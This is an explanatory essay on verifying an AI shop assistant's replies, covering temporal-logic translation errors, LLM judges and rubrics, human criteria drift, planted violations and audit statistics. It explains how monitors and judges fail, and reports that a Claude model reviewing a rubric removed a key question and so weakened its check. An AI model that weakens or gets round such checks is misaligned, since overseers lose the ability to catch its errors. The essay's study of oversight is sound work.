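Newer models still make errors when they translate requirements into temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. These models are about a year old, and current ones probably do better. In an earlier study, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o did much worse, correctly translating 49 of 112 aerospace requirements (44%).

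The most dangerous errors produce a formula that stays true when the system breaks the rule. Newcomb and Ochoa found this in 23 of their 450 formulas. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. The models often wrote that if neither condition holds, the override is allowed, which says nothing about what happens when one of them does hold. The shop could make the same mistake with the rule "refunds are allowed except while an account is frozen". If the model writes

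$$\text{always}\,(\neg\,\text{frozen} \rightarrow \text{refund allowed}),$$

a refund to a frozen account doesn't violate the formula, because an implication with a false first half is true. The shop needs "always (refund → ¬frozen)". The wrong version looks reasonable, and its monitor would never raise an alarm about a frozen account.

Short sentences can still be mistranslated. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that success falls as the formula becomes more complex and its time operators more deeply nested, while sentence length has a less consistent effect. A formula can also have the right structure but refer to the wrong events. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), this was the main reason that GPT-4o, now an old model, got only 8.3% of formulas right without examples. Code can catch a predicate name that doesn't exist, but not a valid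 predicate used in the wrong place, such as "the assistant called the check" when the shop meant "the check succeeded".

Newcomb and Ochoa had the models explain each formula in words, and they recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The shop can also ask for several translations. Software can compare two LTL formulas exactly and, if they differ, find a trace that satisfies only one of them, such as one check followed by two refunds. A manager who can't read temporal logic can still say whether that conversation should be allowed.

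### When checking is easier than doing the work

Another answer is that a checker can be more reliable than what it checks, because checking can be easier than the original work. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. If each check is much easier than the work it checks, the remaining doubt shrinks quickly, and checking can stop when the doubt is small enough.

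Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Dantas and colleagues describe AutoRocq, in which a language model proposes proofs about programs and the proof tool Rocq accepts or rejects them. The model's mistakes waste time, but they don't lead to false theorems. Program tests work similarly, though they cover only the inputs somebody chose.

The shop can make Rule 2 easier to check by requiring the assistant to quote the policy sentence behind each claim. Code confirms that the sentence exists, and the judge compares one claim with one sentence instead of searching the whole policy. However, this checks less than Rule 2 requires, because the judge may miss an exception in a sentence that the assistant didn't quote.

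For some requirements, checking is no easier than the original task. To decide whether "clean up the PR" permits an agent to overwrite the project's history, a checker has to determine what the user meant, just as the agent did. The checker may also have less information than the agent. Claude Code's classifier, for example, doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Self-review isn't a safe substitute either. Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it.

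Open-ended quality is difficult to verify for a different reason. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied reports on the security of simulated cloud systems. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an overall verdict without a rubric, it passed every report that left out an important weakness, even though it had a complete list of each system's weaknesses. It could find these omissions when a rubric covered them, so the hard part was deciding beforehand that completeness mattered, rather than comparing the report with the list.

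### People who change their minds

People often don't know exactly what they require until they see examples, so even the shop's manager, who wrote Rule 2, may be wrong about what it means. If the manager couldn't be wrong, the chain of verifiers would end with the people who set the requirement, and the shop would only have to make the judge agree with them.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals build checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each, either in code or as prompts for a judge model. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks.

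The participants kept changing their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another had to rethink the rule against hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" for "#Nike". One participant gave some outputs bad marks only to be consistent with earlier marks.

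Two participants also got the same hashtag check, which matched one's marks but not the other's. The first objected only to the symbol, while the second didn't want the model to pick out anything that appeared as a hashtag.

Each session allowed only about 40 minutes with the tool, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because new outputs keep raising new questions, much as new cases do in court. Nine people are too few to show how common drift is, but it is easy to see how it happens. A manager at the shop might accept "a month" in July and reject it in August, after a customer returns headphones on day 31.

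Such a change can be an improvement, but it makes the old labels wrong, so the shop has to relabel the affected examples before measuring the judge again. The proper-noun case is more worrying because the participants relaxed the criterion after seeing how the model behaved. If people do this whenever a model fails often, its measured failure rate falls even though the model hasn't improved. The shop can guard against this by settling the criterion's wording on one set of replies and measuring the judge on another.

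Later work suggests that human labels are still necessary. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, a model wrote a rubric that passed only 2 of 36 correct reports, mainly because it required extras such as advice on fixing each problem. The researchers first tried to improve the rubric by having the model write sample reports with the verdicts they should get, then revise the rubric whenever a judge disagreed. The judge agreed on 71 or 72 of the 72 samples in every round, because the model had written its "good" samples to the same mistaken standard. After three rounds, the rubric still passed only 2 of the 36 correct reports.

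One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised that share to more than 80%, and the rubric caught as many flawed reports as before. The researchers then asked models to review the revised rubric for gaps and ambiguity, without labels. Claude Opus 5.5 called one question vague and removed it. That question asked whether the report covered every other real weakness. The share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

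The same thing happened with human labels on answers based on retrieved passages, a task close to Rule 2. The labels raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 43% to 71%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46%. All the judges and reviewers were Claude models, so models from other companies might behave differently.

Disagreements among judges can't replace labels either. They can reveal which clause of a rubric is ambiguous, but *Agreement Without Alignment* explains that they contain no information about which reading people intended.

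Asgari and colleagues recommend treating a rubric like program code and requiring approval for each change. Their best procedure froze every question that came from people or their labels. It also kept any question that was the only one to catch a particular labelled flaw, and rejected new questions that marked a correct report as failing. In 9 of 10 series of revisions that had made the rubric worse, the procedure kept the rubric's quality within five percentage points of its starting level.

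### Testing the judge with planted violations

The shop can also reject the premise that something has to check every output. It can test the judge and estimate how often it fails, as it does with an ordinary program, instead of checking every verdict.

A planted violation is a reply that the shop has deliberately made wrong. For example, the shop can delete "unopened" from "you can return unopened headphones within 30 days". It also needs harmless near-misses, which change the wording but keep the meaning, such as "if the box is still sealed, you have thirty days". Testing the judge on both shows whether it responds to meaning or only to familiar wording, in which case it may flag the near-miss and pass the violation.

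*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that reverses the criterion and leaves the reply unchanged. A judge that follows its instructions should reverse its verdict too. In 1,000 medical conversations, the verdict reversed for only 17% of one model's replies and 32% of another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites. The result is still a good reason to try this test on the shop's judge.

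Planted violations test a verifier only on mistakes that somebody thought of. Asgari and colleagues' hand-written rubric caught all 60 planted flaws in one test, which alone would have suggested a miss rate of zero. But it caught none of the 12 reports in the same test that omitted a real weakness the rubric's author hadn't known about.

A test set made up mostly of planted violations can also make a useless judge look accurate. The model-written rubric that rejected nearly all correct reports also rejected 98.6% of flawed ones, so it would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of reports are flawed. A judge like that would flag almost every reply in the shop's traffic, though only a few percent break Rule 2. The shop should therefore report false positive and false negative rates separately.

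### An audit of 300 unflagged replies

To find mistakes nobody thought of, people have to read a random sample of the replies the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 600 of 10,000 replies, and a reviewer reads 300 of the other 9,400, chosen at random, and finds no violations.

If 1% of the unflagged replies were violations, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged replies are violations, which is 93 replies. If the reviewer finds one or two, the limit is higher:

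| Violations found in 300 replies | Upper limit on the share missed | Upper limit on violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 93 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 148 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 196 |

This is a useful limit on the number of bad replies that reach customers, but it is much weaker evidence about the judge's miss rate. Suppose people also read all 600 flagged replies and confirm 311 violations. Even after a clean audit, the judge could have missed 93 of 404 violations, or 23%. If its miss rate were 15%, it would have missed about 55, and an audit of 300 replies would still find none of them about 17% of the time.

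The shop has to repeat the audit, because the assistant, the customers and the judge all change. If it audits every month at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve limits is wrong could be as high as 46%. To be 95% confident in all twelve, it needs about 99.6% confidence each month, which raises the limit for a clean audit from 1.0% to 1.8%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every violation in the sample. If they overlook one in five, the limit after a clean audit rises from 93 to about 117. The shop can estimate the miss rate by adding planted violations to the audit without telling reviewers which ones are planted. That estimate may be too optimistic, since planted violations can be easier to spot than real ones.

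All these error rates describe ordinary cases, and they no longer apply once someone can influence what the checker reads.

### Where the regress stops

The regress can end for Rule 1 because the monitor has a proof and the formula is short enough for a manager to test on a few example conversations. That leaves the ordinary question of whether the tool log is accurate.

For Rule 2, the regress doesn't end, but the shop can measure errors instead of adding judges endlessly. A sample of labelled replies shows how often the first judge is wrong, and planted violations show roughly how often the labellers are. These measurements can't detect a mistake that the judge and all the labellers share. If they all accept "a month" for a 30-day deadline, the audit will show no violation, and the shop may learn of the problem only when a customer complains about a return that it refused on day 31.
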